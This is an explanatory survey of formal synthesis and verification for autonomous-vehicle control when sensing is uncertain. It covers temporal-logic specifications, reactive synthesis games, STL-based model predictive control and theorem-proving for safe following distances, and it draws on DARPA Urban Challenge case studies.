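# Formal synthesis and verification of autonomous vehicle control under sensing uncertainty

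## What a proof about a self-driving car says, and where sensing enters

In an autonomous vehicle, software does some or all of the driving. Engineers mostly build confidence in this software by testing it in simulation and on the road and counting the failures. They can also use formal methods, which computer scientists developed to check digital circuits and computer programs. An engineer writes a rule in mathematical notation, for example that the car never comes closer than a certain distance to the car in front, and a model of the car and the traffic around it. The engineer then proves that no behaviour possible in the model breaks the rule. The proof covers every situation in the model, including rare ones that a test drive might miss.

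A proof about a self-driving car applies to a model, but a car on the road acts on sensor data that can be noisy, partial or wrong. Research on formal synthesis and verification under sensing uncertainty is about how to build controllers and prove results about them that remain meaningful with such data.

### The loop from sensors to brakes

A self-driving car repeats the same cycle many times a second. It takes measurements with cameras, radar, laser scanners (lidar), satellite positioning, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Software turns the measurements into a state estimate, a set of numbers for the position, heading and speed of the car and the objects around it. A planner uses the estimate to choose a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car moves, and the cycle starts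 again with new measurements.

The car under design, called the ego vehicle, has a true state, x, which nobody can access directly, and an estimated state, x̂. The controller computes its commands from x̂, but tyre grip, collisions and compliance with traffic law depend on x. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies of machines that couple software to physical processes, describes how an error in state estimation passes into predictions of future states, then into decisions, and finally into braking and steering.

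Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway and changes lanes to move in behind another car travelling at the same speed. The gap stays constant while both hold their speed, so it can become unsafe if the car ahead brakes, or be unsafe from the start if it is shorter than estimated. The true gap is g, the estimated gap is ĝ, and the rule is that g must stay at or above 30 m during the five-second manoeuvre. The 30 m is a round number, equal to the distance either car covers in one second. The distance actually needed depends on reaction time and braking strength, and can be calculated with a formula.

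### Rules as formulas

A specification is a precise statement of what the car must and must not do. Traffic law as written is too loose for a proof, so researchers translate it into temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things unfold over time. One widely used member, linear temporal logic (LTL), is built from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "a pedestrian is on the road" that are either true or false at any moment. LTL represents a drive as a sequence that lists which propositions are true at each step. It has the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and adds operators that refer to time.

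| Operator | Holds now if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| X a ("next") | a holds at the next step | the car brakes at the next step |
| a U b ("until") | b holds now or at some later step, and a holds at every step before that | the car waits until the junction is clear |
| F a ("eventually") | a holds now or at some later step | the car reaches its destination |
| G a ("always") | a holds now and at every later step | the car stays on the road |

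*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses only "next" and "until" as basic temporal operators. It defines "eventually a" as "true until a", and "always a" as "not eventually not a".

*Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, gives the example G(por → (sd U pos)), where por means that a pedestrian is on the road, sd that the ego vehicle is slowing down, and pos that the pedestrian has reached the sidewalk. The formula requires that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car keeps slowing down until that pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. "Until" holds only if its right-hand side eventually becomes true, so a pedestrian who stays on the road forever makes the formula false whatever the car does. No controller can therefore guarantee the formula without an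 assumption that pedestrians finish crossing.

A formula that excludes some outcome at all times is called a safety specification, but the name can be misleading. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification in this sense, although changing lanes is acceptable driving.

LTL can specify the order of events but not their timing. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and replaces true-or-false propositions with inequalities over real-valued quantities. A speed limit becomes G[0,T](v(t) < v_max), which means that the speed stays below the maximum from the start of the scenario to its end at time T. The lane-change rule becomes G[0,5](g(t) ≥ 30).

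STL also has a score, called robustness, for how strongly a drive satisfies a formula. In Tumova and colleagues' definition, the inequality μ ≥ 0 has score μ, so g ≥ 30 has score g − 30. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "always" takes the smallest score over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. The drive satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative.

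Suppose the gap at one-second intervals during the lane change is 38, 36, 33, 34, 35 and 35 m, with no lower value in between. The scores are 8, 6, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the formula as a whole scores the smallest of these, 3 m. If the gaps are estimates, each wrong by at most ε, the true score lies between 3 − ε and 3 + ε, because changing every number in a list by at most ε changes the smallest by at most ε. If the sensors are accurate to within 2 m, the car kept the rule. If they are accurate only to within 4 m, the true gap may have fallen to 29 m, even though the estimates satisfied the formula throughout. The same bound holds for any STL formula whose inequalities each have an error of at most ε, because the score uses only minima, maxima and changes of sign.

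### What "proved" means

Formal verification proves that an existing controller or plan meets the specification in every case the model allows. In formal synthesis, an algorithm takes the specification and computes a controller that meets it by construction. Both problems are generally decidable for LTL, which means that some algorithm always reaches an answer, and the usual methods work on discrete graphs and games. Tumova and colleagues note that both are generally undecidable for STL.

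By either route the result is an implication. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give it a general form, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

(model ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ A ⇒ (real car ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", Ĝ is the rule as a statement about the model, G is the corresponding statement about the car on the road, and A stands for the assumptions that connect the two. Mathematics can settle whether the model satisfies Ĝ, but whether A holds depends on the particular car and its surroundings. If A fails, the car may still avoid a crash, but the proof gives no reason to expect that it will. Li and colleagues also require assumptions to be falsifiable. They excluded phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably" from their study because no observation could show them to be wrong.

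A guarantee for the lane change might be that the two cars never collide if the estimated gap at the start is at least 30 m and within 2 m of the true gap, the car ahead never brakes harder than the ego vehicle can, and the ego vehicle brakes fully within half a second of the car ahead. The true gap is then at least 28 m, and the half-second delay at 30 m/s reduces it by at most 15 m, leaving at least 13 m. If the estimate could be off by 20 m instead of 2 m, the true gap at the start could be only 10 m, and the cars could collide even though the planner followed its rule.

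### Four ways for the estimate to be wrong

Sensing uncertainty is any difference between the estimate and the truth. Khan and colleagues use the traditional division into aleatoric uncertainty, which is natural randomness such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more data or better models. When proving something about a car, it helps more to sort errors by how they affect the proof.

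Noise in position and speed is the mildest sensing problem. When the error has a known bound, the designer proves the rule for every true state within that bound of the estimate, which requires a larger margin. To keep a true gap of at least 30 m when the error can be up to 2 m, the software must keep an estimated gap of at least 32 m. The effect of a speed error grows with time, so an error of 1 m/s in the speed of the car ahead puts the predicted gap off by 5 m at the end of a five-second manoeuvre. Many kinds of noise have no hard bound. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of any size is possible, so the guarantee must be probabilistic.

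Missed and false objects are harder to handle, because a margin in metres can't account for them. The rule in the proof typically covers only the objects in the state estimate. If the car in the next lane is missing from that list, the proof can correctly guarantee a gap of at least 30 m to every listed car without ruling out a collision with the missing one. If the list includes a car that doesn't exist, the proof against collisions still holds, but the planner may find no permissible plan, or may brake hard in front of following traffic. Mislabelled objects also cause problems. At the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, the entry Caroline tried to pass a stopped vehicle that its software had interpreted as a stationary obstacle, according to the team's own account, *Caroline* (2014).

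Even accurate sensors can leave part of the road unseen. *Trajectory Optimization and Situational Analysis Framework for Autonomous Overtaking With Visibility Maximization* (Andersen, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2020) addresses overtaking unexpected obstacles in city traffic, where such blind spots arise. In the lane-change example, a lorry may hide a car that is about to enter the same gap from the far side. A stretch of road where the estimate contains no objects may be empty or merely unobserved, and a sound proof has to assume that a vehicle could emerge from any unobserved stretch. The proof also needs an assumption about how fast that vehicle might be going, and a pessimistic one can keep the ego vehicle from moving at all.

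Errors in the map or in localisation affect how the software interprets its measurements of other cars, but not the measurements themselves. "In the lane" refers to lane boundaries, which the software often takes from a map and places around the car using its estimated position. An error of two metres, about half the width of a lane, can assign the car ahead to the wrong lane. The controller then keeps its gap to the wrong vehicle. Increasing the gap does not fix this, because the formula no longer describes what its author meant.

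### The 2007 Urban Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Urban Challenge in Victorville, California, on 3 November 2007. Eleven driverless vehicles shared a closed course with each other and human-driven traffic, and had to obey the California traffic code. The race gave formal methods researchers a concrete driving problem. In *Automatically synthesizing a planning and control subsystem for the DARPA urban challenge*, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2008) automatically generated a planner from a high-level description of the task and the traffic rules. The planner meets the requirements of the challenge "if the information gathered by the sensor is correct". They also say the approach eliminates human error, which is fair for the programming step, but a person still writes the specification.

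The more general method of Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, takes a robot model, a class of admissible environments and a task in a fragment of LTL. It guarantees that the robot will carry out the task if the model is accurate and the environment belongs to that class. Other researchers applied synthesis to fuller sets of urban traffic rules in 2011. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error*, Johnson and Kress-Gazit took controllers that are certain to meet their specifications when sensing is perfect and calculated the probability that they still do when it is not.

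The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered Alice, a converted Ford van with ten cameras, eight laser radars and two ordinary radars, in the DARPA Urban Challenge. Burdick, duToit and colleagues report in *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that Alice drove about 300 miles autonomously in preparation and completed two of the three qualification tests. It failed to qualify because of the other test, which involved left turns into moving traffic.

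Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, traces the failure to three software components that each did what its designers intended. A path planner produced waypoints. A reactive module braked hard whenever the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from the path. A low-level controller limited how fast the wheels could be steered at low speed, to protect the steering gear. As the van pulled away slowly at the junction, the planner gave it a path with a sharp left turn, which the steering limit kept it from following. The van strayed, the reactive module braked, and the planner issued a new path with an even sharper turn. The cycle repeated, and Alice stuttered in the middle of the intersection, close to a collision. The fault had not appeared in thousands of hours of simulation or more than 300 miles of driving. Mitra,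 Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) write that the team had tested each component against "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others.

So a faulty state estimate was not the cause, but sensing did cause trouble in the test without traffic. Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2008), in *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment*, report that on the first run a misalignment between the road and DARPA's digital map pushed the planner through its more aggressive modes and then into a failure mode. For the second run, the team cut the required clearance around obstacles to its smallest setting and relied on low speed near them, and Alice finished in a little over 23 minutes. The decision logic did not explicitly account for uncertainty because the team, which had planned to add this, ran out of time.

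In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Vehicle System*, Caltech researchers later used model checking, an automatic search through all the states of a finite model, to verify that Alice's software modules agreed on the vehicle's state. The whole system had too many states to check at once, so they broke the requirements down by component.

*Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, analyses the merging failure. It models the controller and van together as a hybrid automaton, a state machine whose variables also evolve continuously under differential equations, and looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. One can check a candidate set without solving the differential equations, by showing that each periodic control action keeps the state inside the set and that the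 motion at its boundary between actions does not lead outward. The invariants for Alice bound the van's distance from its path, its heading error and its speed. They hold if the brakes do not trigger too often, the path's turns are not too sharp for their length, and the controller updates quickly enough for the top speed. The proof gives each condition a precise value, which the original team had lacked, in terms of the vehicle and the controller.

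Mitra and colleagues' model assumes that the controller reads the vehicle's true position, heading and speed at regular intervals, rather than estimates of them. The proof therefore covers a van whose navigation system is exact at each reading. The framework would allow noise to be added as an input.

### What published guarantees rest on

Alice is only one case, but Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time monitoring of cyber-physical systems, the class of software-controlled machines that includes self-driving cars. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more labels, 637 in all. The lane-change examples in the table illustrate the categories.

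| Category of assumption | Share of labels | What it would be in the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | simple equations describe the car's motion closely enough |
| External constraints | 19.0% | the car ahead never brakes harder than a stated limit |
| Physical | 18.7% | full braking starts within half a second |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | the estimated gap is within 2 m of the true gap |

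Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee labels. Yet assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. Analyses often represent uncertainty as a fixed worst-case bound, with no indication of how likely it is to be exceeded.

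The counts come from hand labelling, and the category for abstract models is so broad that it may include some assumptions about sensing. The corpus also covers far more than cars, and engineers may have checked conditions that a paper left out for lack of space. Even so, 8.5% is a small share for the part of the system that supplies every controller with its inputs.

Some papers state the condition explicitly. Li and colleagues single out a 2021 method by Yang and Ozay, whose safety guarantee holds if the pattern of lost measurements stays within a stated limit, for example at most k missing in any m consecutive measurements. With ten measurements a second and at most one missing in any five, the controller in the lane change never waits more than 0.2 seconds for fresh data, during which the car travels 6 metres.

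## Controllers generated from traffic rules when sensing is assumed correct

*Synthesis of provably correct controllers for autonomous vehicles in urban environments* (Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli, 2011) expresses all the ordinary road-driving requirements of the DARPA Urban Challenge as LTL formulas, including those on merging, stop lines and the order in which cars leave a junction. An algorithm then computes a controller that satisfies the formulas whenever a list of assumptions about the traffic and the car's sensors holds, including that the sensors report the surroundings accurately.

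### The road model and the passing rule

The model represents a road network as lanes joined by intersections. Each lane is a set of points on the ground with a direction of travel, a speed limit, entry and exit points, a marker for whether it ends in a stop line, and a list of adjacent lanes a car can move into. Each intersection has a speed limit and a list of possible turns.

The software sets the controlled variables, which are the ego vehicle's position, direction and speed. The environment variables, which it cannot set, are the positions of fixed obstacles and the position, direction and speed of every other vehicle.

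Some rules are short in this notation. Keeping a metre away from everything is G(distance to the nearest obstacle or vehicle ≥ 1 m). Passing takes more work, because whether the car may drive in the oncoming lane depends on what it did before. DARPA required a car to stop fully and check for oncoming traffic before crossing a double yellow line, to leave a minimum distance to the obstacle when pulling out, and to return to its lane within a set range of distances beyond it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define a proposition, here called p, that works as a permission to pass. It becomes true one step after all of these hold together:

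- the car is in its own lane, facing the right way
- an obstacle blocks that lane ahead
- the car's speed is zero
- no vehicle in the left lane is driving towards it

After that, p stays true until the car has finished passing. Write "own" for driving in a lane in its proper direction and "opp" for driving in a lane against it. The passing rules then become, slightly simplified:

| Formula | Effect |
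|---|---|
| G(¬p → own) | without permission, the car stays out of the oncoming lane |
| G((p ∧ own ∧ (p U opp)) → distance to obstacle ahead ≥ D₁) | a car about to pull out has enough room in front of it |
| G(opp → (opp U (right lane free, or obstacle at least D₂ behind))) | the car stays out until it has room to return |

The definition of p includes the longest permitted return distance, D₃, so p turns false once the obstacle is that far behind. The stay-in-lane formula then forces the car back into its lane. The definition also contains the only check for oncoming traffic, which happens once, before the car pulls out. If a vehicle appears in the left lane later, p stays true, and only the one-metre rule protects the car.

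### From a road to a game

The algorithms that solve LTL problems need a finite number of states, but a car's position is continuous. The usual remedy is a finite abstraction, which divides the road into cells so that each proposition has a single truth value throughout each cell. An arrow joins one cell to another if some low-level controller can steer the car from the first into the second without leaving the two. In the 2011 example, the road is two cells wide, one per lane. The car follows a very simple model in which the software sets its velocity directly, up to 1 unit along each axis, and a disturbance of up to 0.1 pushes it off course.

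A path through this graph would be enough on an empty road, but in traffic the right move depends on what other drivers do. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) distinguishes planning, which finds one fixed sequence of inputs, from reactive synthesis, which finds a strategy that picks each input after observing what has happened so far. Reactive synthesis guarantees that the specification holds whatever the environment does, so the algorithm solves a two-player game in which the environment tries to violate the specification and the car tries to satisfy it. Other drivers rarely want a crash, but a strategy that wins against a hostile opponent also works against every other behaviour in the model.

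For arbitrary LTL formulas, the number of states can grow double-exponentially, so researchers mostly use a restricted class called GR(1) (generalised reactivity). Its formulas have the form "if the environment obeys its rules and keeps reaching its goals, the car does the same with its own". According to *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024), solving the resulting game between the car and its environment takes, in the worst case, time proportional to the cube of the number of states.

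### A game small enough to solve by hand

The ego vehicle has stopped in the right lane behind a broken-down lorry. It can be at R, its current position, or at L, beside the lorry in the oncoming lane. One move from L takes it back into the right lane past the lorry, and it wins. One other car is approaching in the oncoming lane. That car is in cell 2 (far away), cell 1 (close) or cell 0 (the same place as L), or it has gone past. In each round the ego vehicle moves first, and then the other car either stays or advances one cell. The ego vehicle loses if it is at L while the other car is in cell 0.

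The solution works backwards from the win. If the ego vehicle is at L and the other car is not in cell 0, the ego vehicle moves on and wins. The table gives the options at R.

| Other car | If the ego vehicle pulls out | If it waits | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 2 | the car reaches cell 1 at most, and the ego vehicle gets past | the car is in cell 2 or 1 | pull out |
| cell 1 | the car can advance to cell 0 and crash | the car is in cell 1 or 0 | wait |
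| cell 0 | immediate crash | the car stays or leaves | wait |
| gone | the ego vehicle gets past | nothing changes | pull out |

If the other car can stay in cell 0 forever, the ego vehicle never gets past the lorry. So the game needs the assumption that the other car keeps moving. The 2011 paper also assumes that other vehicles "move infinitely often". Under this assumption, the strategy in the last column wins from every row. In LTL, the strategy satisfies GF(the other car moves) → (G ¬(ego at L ∧ car in cell 0) ∧ F(past the lorry)).

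The limit of one cell per round is just as important, because if the other car could cover two, pulling out while it was in cell 2 could end in a crash. If a round lasts four seconds and oncoming cars never exceed 15 m/s, each cell must be at least 60 m long, so "far away" starts at least 120 m from the near end of cell 0.

### Planning a few cells at a time

Realistic games are much larger. N variables that each take M values can produce up to M^N states. Five vehicles on a road of two lanes and 100 cells per lane have 200⁵, or 320 billion, possible arrangements.

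The 2011 paper limits this growth with a receding horizon, planning a short distance ahead and replanning on the way. The method orders the cells by how close they are to the destination and solves a small game for each stretch. In each game, the car may start anywhere in the stretch, must obey all the rules, and must reach a stretch closer to the destination. The car follows one solution until it has made progress, then switches to the next. Each solution must leave the car in a state from which the next game has a solution, so the designer adds a condition, the receding-horizon invariant, that must hold throughout. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains the method on a grid of road cells and describes it as a partial remedy that works for systems with a certain structure.

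If the horizon is too short, the small games may have no solution. The software tool TuLiP confirmed that a horizon of two cells was enough for the 2011 example. The resulting controllers had between 571 and 2,434 states, and each took 0.7 to 6.5 seconds to compute on a laptop. In simulation, the car waited for oncoming traffic before passing an obstacle and took its turn at a stop line.

### Rules as constraints in an optimisation

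The second route does not use a grid of cells, because a grid poorly represents the real-valued distances and deadlines in STL rules. The planner writes the car's motion over the next few seconds as linear equations and adds the STL formula as further constraints. A solver then finds the inputs that satisfy all the constraints and minimize a chosen objective. The car applies the first input, measures its new state and repeats the optimization, a scheme known as model predictive control. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives two ways to translate STL formulas into constraints and applies them to a heating system and a small power grid.

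The translation uses the robustness score, which consists of minima and maxima. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write the minimum r of scores ρ₁, …, ρₙ as

- r ≤ ρᵢ for every i
- z₁ + … + zₙ ≥ 1, where each zᵢ is 0 or 1
- ρᵢ − (1 − zᵢ)M ≤ r ≤ ρᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)M

where M is a very large number. If zᵢ is 1, the last line forces r to equal ρᵢ, and if zᵢ is 0, the line has no effect. For the lane-change scores 8, 6, 3, 4, 5 and 5 from the previous section, r cannot exceed 3 and must equal one of the scores, so it is 3. Requiring r to be positive then enforces the rule. For a maximum, the first inequality is reversed.

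A linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1 is a mixed-integer linear program. Each such variable can represent a choice, such as passing before or after an oncoming car, and can double the number of combinations to search, so long formulas are slow to solve. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits a formula into pieces that cover separate time spans. *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic* (Kurtz and Lin, 2021) uses a larger set of constraints that the solver can search more efficiently. In simulations of a robot on a grid, this could cut computing times by several orders of magnitude.

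Repeated optimisation, unlike the game, can leave the car halfway through a manoeuvre with no permitted plan. Ghosh and colleagues simulated two such cases. In the first, the ego vehicle starts from rest behind a stationary car and tries to change lanes, with a slowing car ahead in the other lane and an accelerating one behind. After 1.2 seconds, every plan leads to a collision with the car behind. In the second, the ego vehicle enters a junction on a green light to turn left and waits in the middle for oncoming traffic. The light turns red while it waits, so it can't continue without breaking the traffic-light rule.

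When this happens, the solver returns a set of conflicting constraints in which removing any one would resolve the conflict. The algorithm traces these constraints back to parts of the formula and looks for the smallest total loosening of their numerical limits that makes a plan possible. The model uses scaled-down distances, with lane centres 0.4 units apart, so the limits in the table are not in metres.

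| | Lane change | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| No plan left after | 1.2 s | 2.1 s |
| Constraints in conflict | 39 | 56 |
| Solver time | 2 s | 5 s |
| Acceleration limit, before and after repair | 1 → 3.5 | 1 → 11.903 |
| Speed limit, before and after repair | 1 → 1.54 | 1 → 2.42 |

Two to five seconds is too long to wait in the middle of a junction, but Ghosh and colleagues intend the tool for debugging specifications at design time. The designer also has to judge whether the left-turn repair is feasible. It may be possible to raise the original acceleration limit if it was set for comfort, but a twelvefold increase is physically impossible if the limit reflects what the tyres can do.

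### Checking an overtaking manoeuvre before it starts

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Robust satisfiability check and online control synthesis for uncertain systems under signal temporal logic specifications*, check in advance whether the controller could reach a state where it has no permissible input. For each part of an STL formula, they compute the set of states from which the car can satisfy that part under every permitted disturbance, and they arrange these sets in a tree that mirrors the formula. If the tree shows that the car can satisfy the formula from its starting state, the controller will have a permissible input at every later step.

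In their example, a car has 80 seconds to reach a target zone about 115 m ahead. A broken-down vehicle blocks its lane between 45 and 50 m, and another car is approaching in the left lane. At every 0.2-second step, a disturbance can change each of the car's two position coordinates and its speed by up to 0.05. The specification lets the car overtake quickly or slowly. To overtake quickly, it must enter a passing zone, from 35 to 60 m, within 16 seconds and avoid the stretch of the left lane that the oncoming car covers in that time. To overtake slowly, it must enter the zone between 16 and 32 seconds and avoid the stretch that the oncoming car covers afterwards.

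If the oncoming car starts at 95 m and drives at 2 m/s, it is still at about 63 m after 16 seconds, beyond the passing zone, so only quick overtaking is feasible. If it starts at 80 m and drives at 3 m/s, it has already driven through the zone by then, so only slow overtaking is feasible.

Building the tree took 59.1 seconds. Over 100 simulated runs, each control step then took 0.31 seconds to compute on average, ranging from 0.23 to 1.07. Even the fastest step took longer than the 0.2 seconds it had to control, so this version, which ran in Matlab on a laptop, could not have driven a car in real time. A mixed-integer program would have had to cover 400 steps, which Yu and colleagues consider impractical because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

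The guarantee applies to the formula as written, and the quick-overtaking formula has a gap. It lets the car enter the passing zone as late as 16 seconds after the start and take another 15 seconds to leave, but it blocks off the oncoming car's path only for the first 16 seconds. A car that enters at 16 seconds and continues at 1.7 m/s would satisfy the formula and still meet the oncoming car at about 24 seconds. They would meet at 48 m, beside the broken-down vehicle, where the overtaking car has to be in the left lane.

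### When no controller exists

There may be no controller that satisfies a given set of rules. In the LTL game, the tool then returns the starting states from which the environment can force a violation. One remedy is to assume more about the environment, though each assumption narrows the range of traffic that the proof covers. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues needed eleven assumptions before their traffic rules had a solution, including that the road is never completely blocked, that other vehicles stay in their lanes and do not hit the ego vehicle when it stops, and that the oncoming lane is clear infinitely often.

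The other remedy is to weaken the rules, but an automatic procedure can weaken the wrong one. In a small example by Ghosh and colleagues, two cars approach a crossing and must not both be inside a box around its centre. The ego vehicle must also accelerate at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², which makes a violation unavoidable. The procedure shrank the box because that was the smallest numerical change. Lowering the minimum acceleration to 0.68 m/s² would have kept the original box, but it counted as a larger change. The designer can prevent this by giving the collision rule a higher weight.

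Another of their examples is a race in which the ego vehicle must keep a speed of at least 0.5 if the other car starts at 0.5 or more. The other car starts at 0.55 and the ego vehicle starts from rest, so the rule fails immediately. If the designer prefers to change assumptions, the algorithm raises the threshold for the other car to 0.56, and the rule then holds only because its assumption is false. If the designer prefers to change the requirement, the algorithm lowers the minimum speed to −0.01, which is almost no constraint. A sensible repair would start the speed rule after 0.6 seconds. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) develops this idea into a method that relaxes time limits as little as possible.

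Chaudhari (2014), in *Algorithms for Autonomous Urban Navigation with Formal Specifications*, keeps the traffic rules fixed and looks for the route that breaks them least. The work was motivated by the Urban Challenge, where the car from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) treated the left lane as an obstacle but dropped that restriction after 15 seconds without progress. Many such hand-set exceptions are hard to debug together. Chaudhari instead measures a violation by how much time would have to be cut from the drive for the rest to obey the rule, multiplied by a weight. The rules are also ranked, with staying off the pavement first, not crossing a solid line second, and driving in the correct direction and not crossing a dotted line together in third place. A route that crosses a solid line once therefore ranks above one that crosses it twice, however long either spends in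 the wrong lane. On a golf cart in Singapore, at about 10 km/h, the algorithm overtook a stalled car by using the oncoming lane and then returned to its own.

### One missed car

The 2011 paper assumes that the car can obtain the state of its environment "accurately at run time through the onboard sensors". It also lists eleven assumptions, including that the car always detects obstacles and other vehicles before it comes within one cell of them.

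In the worked game, suppose the other car is in cell 1 and the detector misses it for one round. The state estimate then contains no oncoming car, as if the car had already passed, so the ego vehicle follows its strategy and pulls out. The other car advances to cell 0, and the two collide. A miss in cell 2 would do no harm, because the strategy is to pull out in that case anyway. If the software keeps reporting a nonexistent car in cell 0, the ego vehicle never leaves R.

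Waiting also makes a collision more likely, because the strategy pulls out the first time the lane looks clear. If the detector independently misses the car in 1% of rounds and the ego vehicle has to wait for five rounds, the probability that it pulls out while the lane is occupied is about 4.9%. In the 2011 passing rule, one wrong reading is enough to make p true, and p stays true even if the next measurement detects the car again.

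The optimisation methods depend on the detector in the same way. Yu and colleagues include a disturbance to the car's motion, but their controller still measures the resulting state exactly. If the detector misses another car, the constraints for that car drop out of the problem, so the solver finds a plan more easily and reports no error.

An object can also be misclassified in the estimate. At the Urban Challenge, Cornell University's car stalled in the road, and MIT's car planned a route around it. As MIT's car came close, a fail-safe rule made Cornell's car move forward, and they collided. One of the three causes Chaudhari names is that MIT's software had not recognised the stalled car as likely to move. In the 2011 model's terms, the software had classified a vehicle as a fixed obstacle, which the passing rule lets a car pull out around once the oncoming lane is clear.

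Treating unobserved road as possibly occupied solves part of the problem. In the worked game, the ego vehicle would then pull out only after observing that cells 0 and 1 are empty. *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* (2022) works toward this, in what it calls a first step, by applying GR(1) synthesis to a car that has only partial information about its surroundings and learns more as it drives. This caution helps when a lorry hides part of the road, but not when the detector has a clear view of a car and reports an empty lane. Later methods handle other errors by attaching probabilities to STL inequalities or by replanning when the map turns out to be wrong.

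## Machine-checked proofs for following, lane changes and overtaking

Unlike the synthesis methods above, theorem proving does not require dividing the road into cells or limiting the plan to a few seconds. An engineer writes the controller and the car's motion as one mathematical model, states the safety rule as a theorem about it, and proves the theorem in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step. Speeds, distances and braking strengths appear as symbols, so one proof covers every value that meets the theorem's conditions. However, a person usually has to supply the main idea of the proof.

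### A proof about stopping in time

Many driving proofs use differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer developed for hybrid systems, where discrete decisions alternate with continuous motion. A dL model is a small program that can set a variable, pick an arbitrary value, test a condition, or let its variables evolve under a differential equation. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α, which suits safety rules, while ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run, which suits goals.

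Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary lorry at distance d and speed v. It can brake at b or accelerate at A, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The model repeats two steps any number of times:

- Control: the car brakes, or it may accelerate if d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).
- Motion: for at most T seconds, d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the chosen rate without dropping below zero.

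The theorem is that the remaining distance d never becomes negative. The proof uses an invariant, v² ≤ 2bd, because the control loop can repeat any number of times and the repetitions cannot all be checked one by one. The invariant means that a car moving at speed v and braking at rate b can still stop within d, so d cannot be negative while the invariant holds. The proof must then show that one round of control and motion preserves the invariant.

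While the car brakes, v² and 2bd both fall at the rate 2bv, so the inequality still holds. If the car accelerates for T seconds, its speed becomes v + AT and it covers vT + AT²/2 of the distance. The test in the control step is the invariant evaluated at that later state, and accelerating for less time takes less distance.

KeYmaera X, the prover for dL, has tactics that automate steps like these. It passes the remaining arithmetic to outside software such as the Wolfram Engine, so the proofs also depend on that software being correct.

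With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the car may accelerate if the lorry is at least 42.8 m away. Suppose the sensor reports 43 m when the true distance is 41 m. If the car brakes at once, it stops a metre short of the lorry. If it accelerates for 0.1 s and then brakes, it hits the lorry at about 4.3 m/s (15 km/h). The theorem covers only a controller that reads d exactly.

### Obstacle avoidance with a bounded position error

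One repair is to include the sensing error in the model. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer did this for ground robots in 2013 by letting the position reading be off by up to a distance Δ. Because the obstacles in their model can move and hit a stopped robot, they prove passive safety, meaning that the robot is never moving when a collision happens.

The robot needs room to stop, plus the distance an obstacle with top speed V can cover in the meantime, plus Δ. In simplified form, it may accelerate only if the measured distance exceeds

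vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) + V(T + (v + AT)/b) + Δ.

For a robot at 5 m/s with A = 1 m/s², b = 4 m/s², T = 0.1 s and obstacles that move at up to 2 m/s, the first four terms add up to 6.5 m. A position error of up to 0.5 m raises the threshold to 7.0 m.

Passive safety is a weak property for a motorway, where a car that stops in its lane creates a new danger. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger version, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave obstacles enough room to avoid a collision themselves.

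### How much room to leave behind a moving car

A rule for stationary lorries makes the ego vehicle too cautious behind moving traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a different rule as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS assumes a reasonable worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at up to b_max, while the ego vehicle accelerates at up to a for its response time t and then brakes at b_min or harder.

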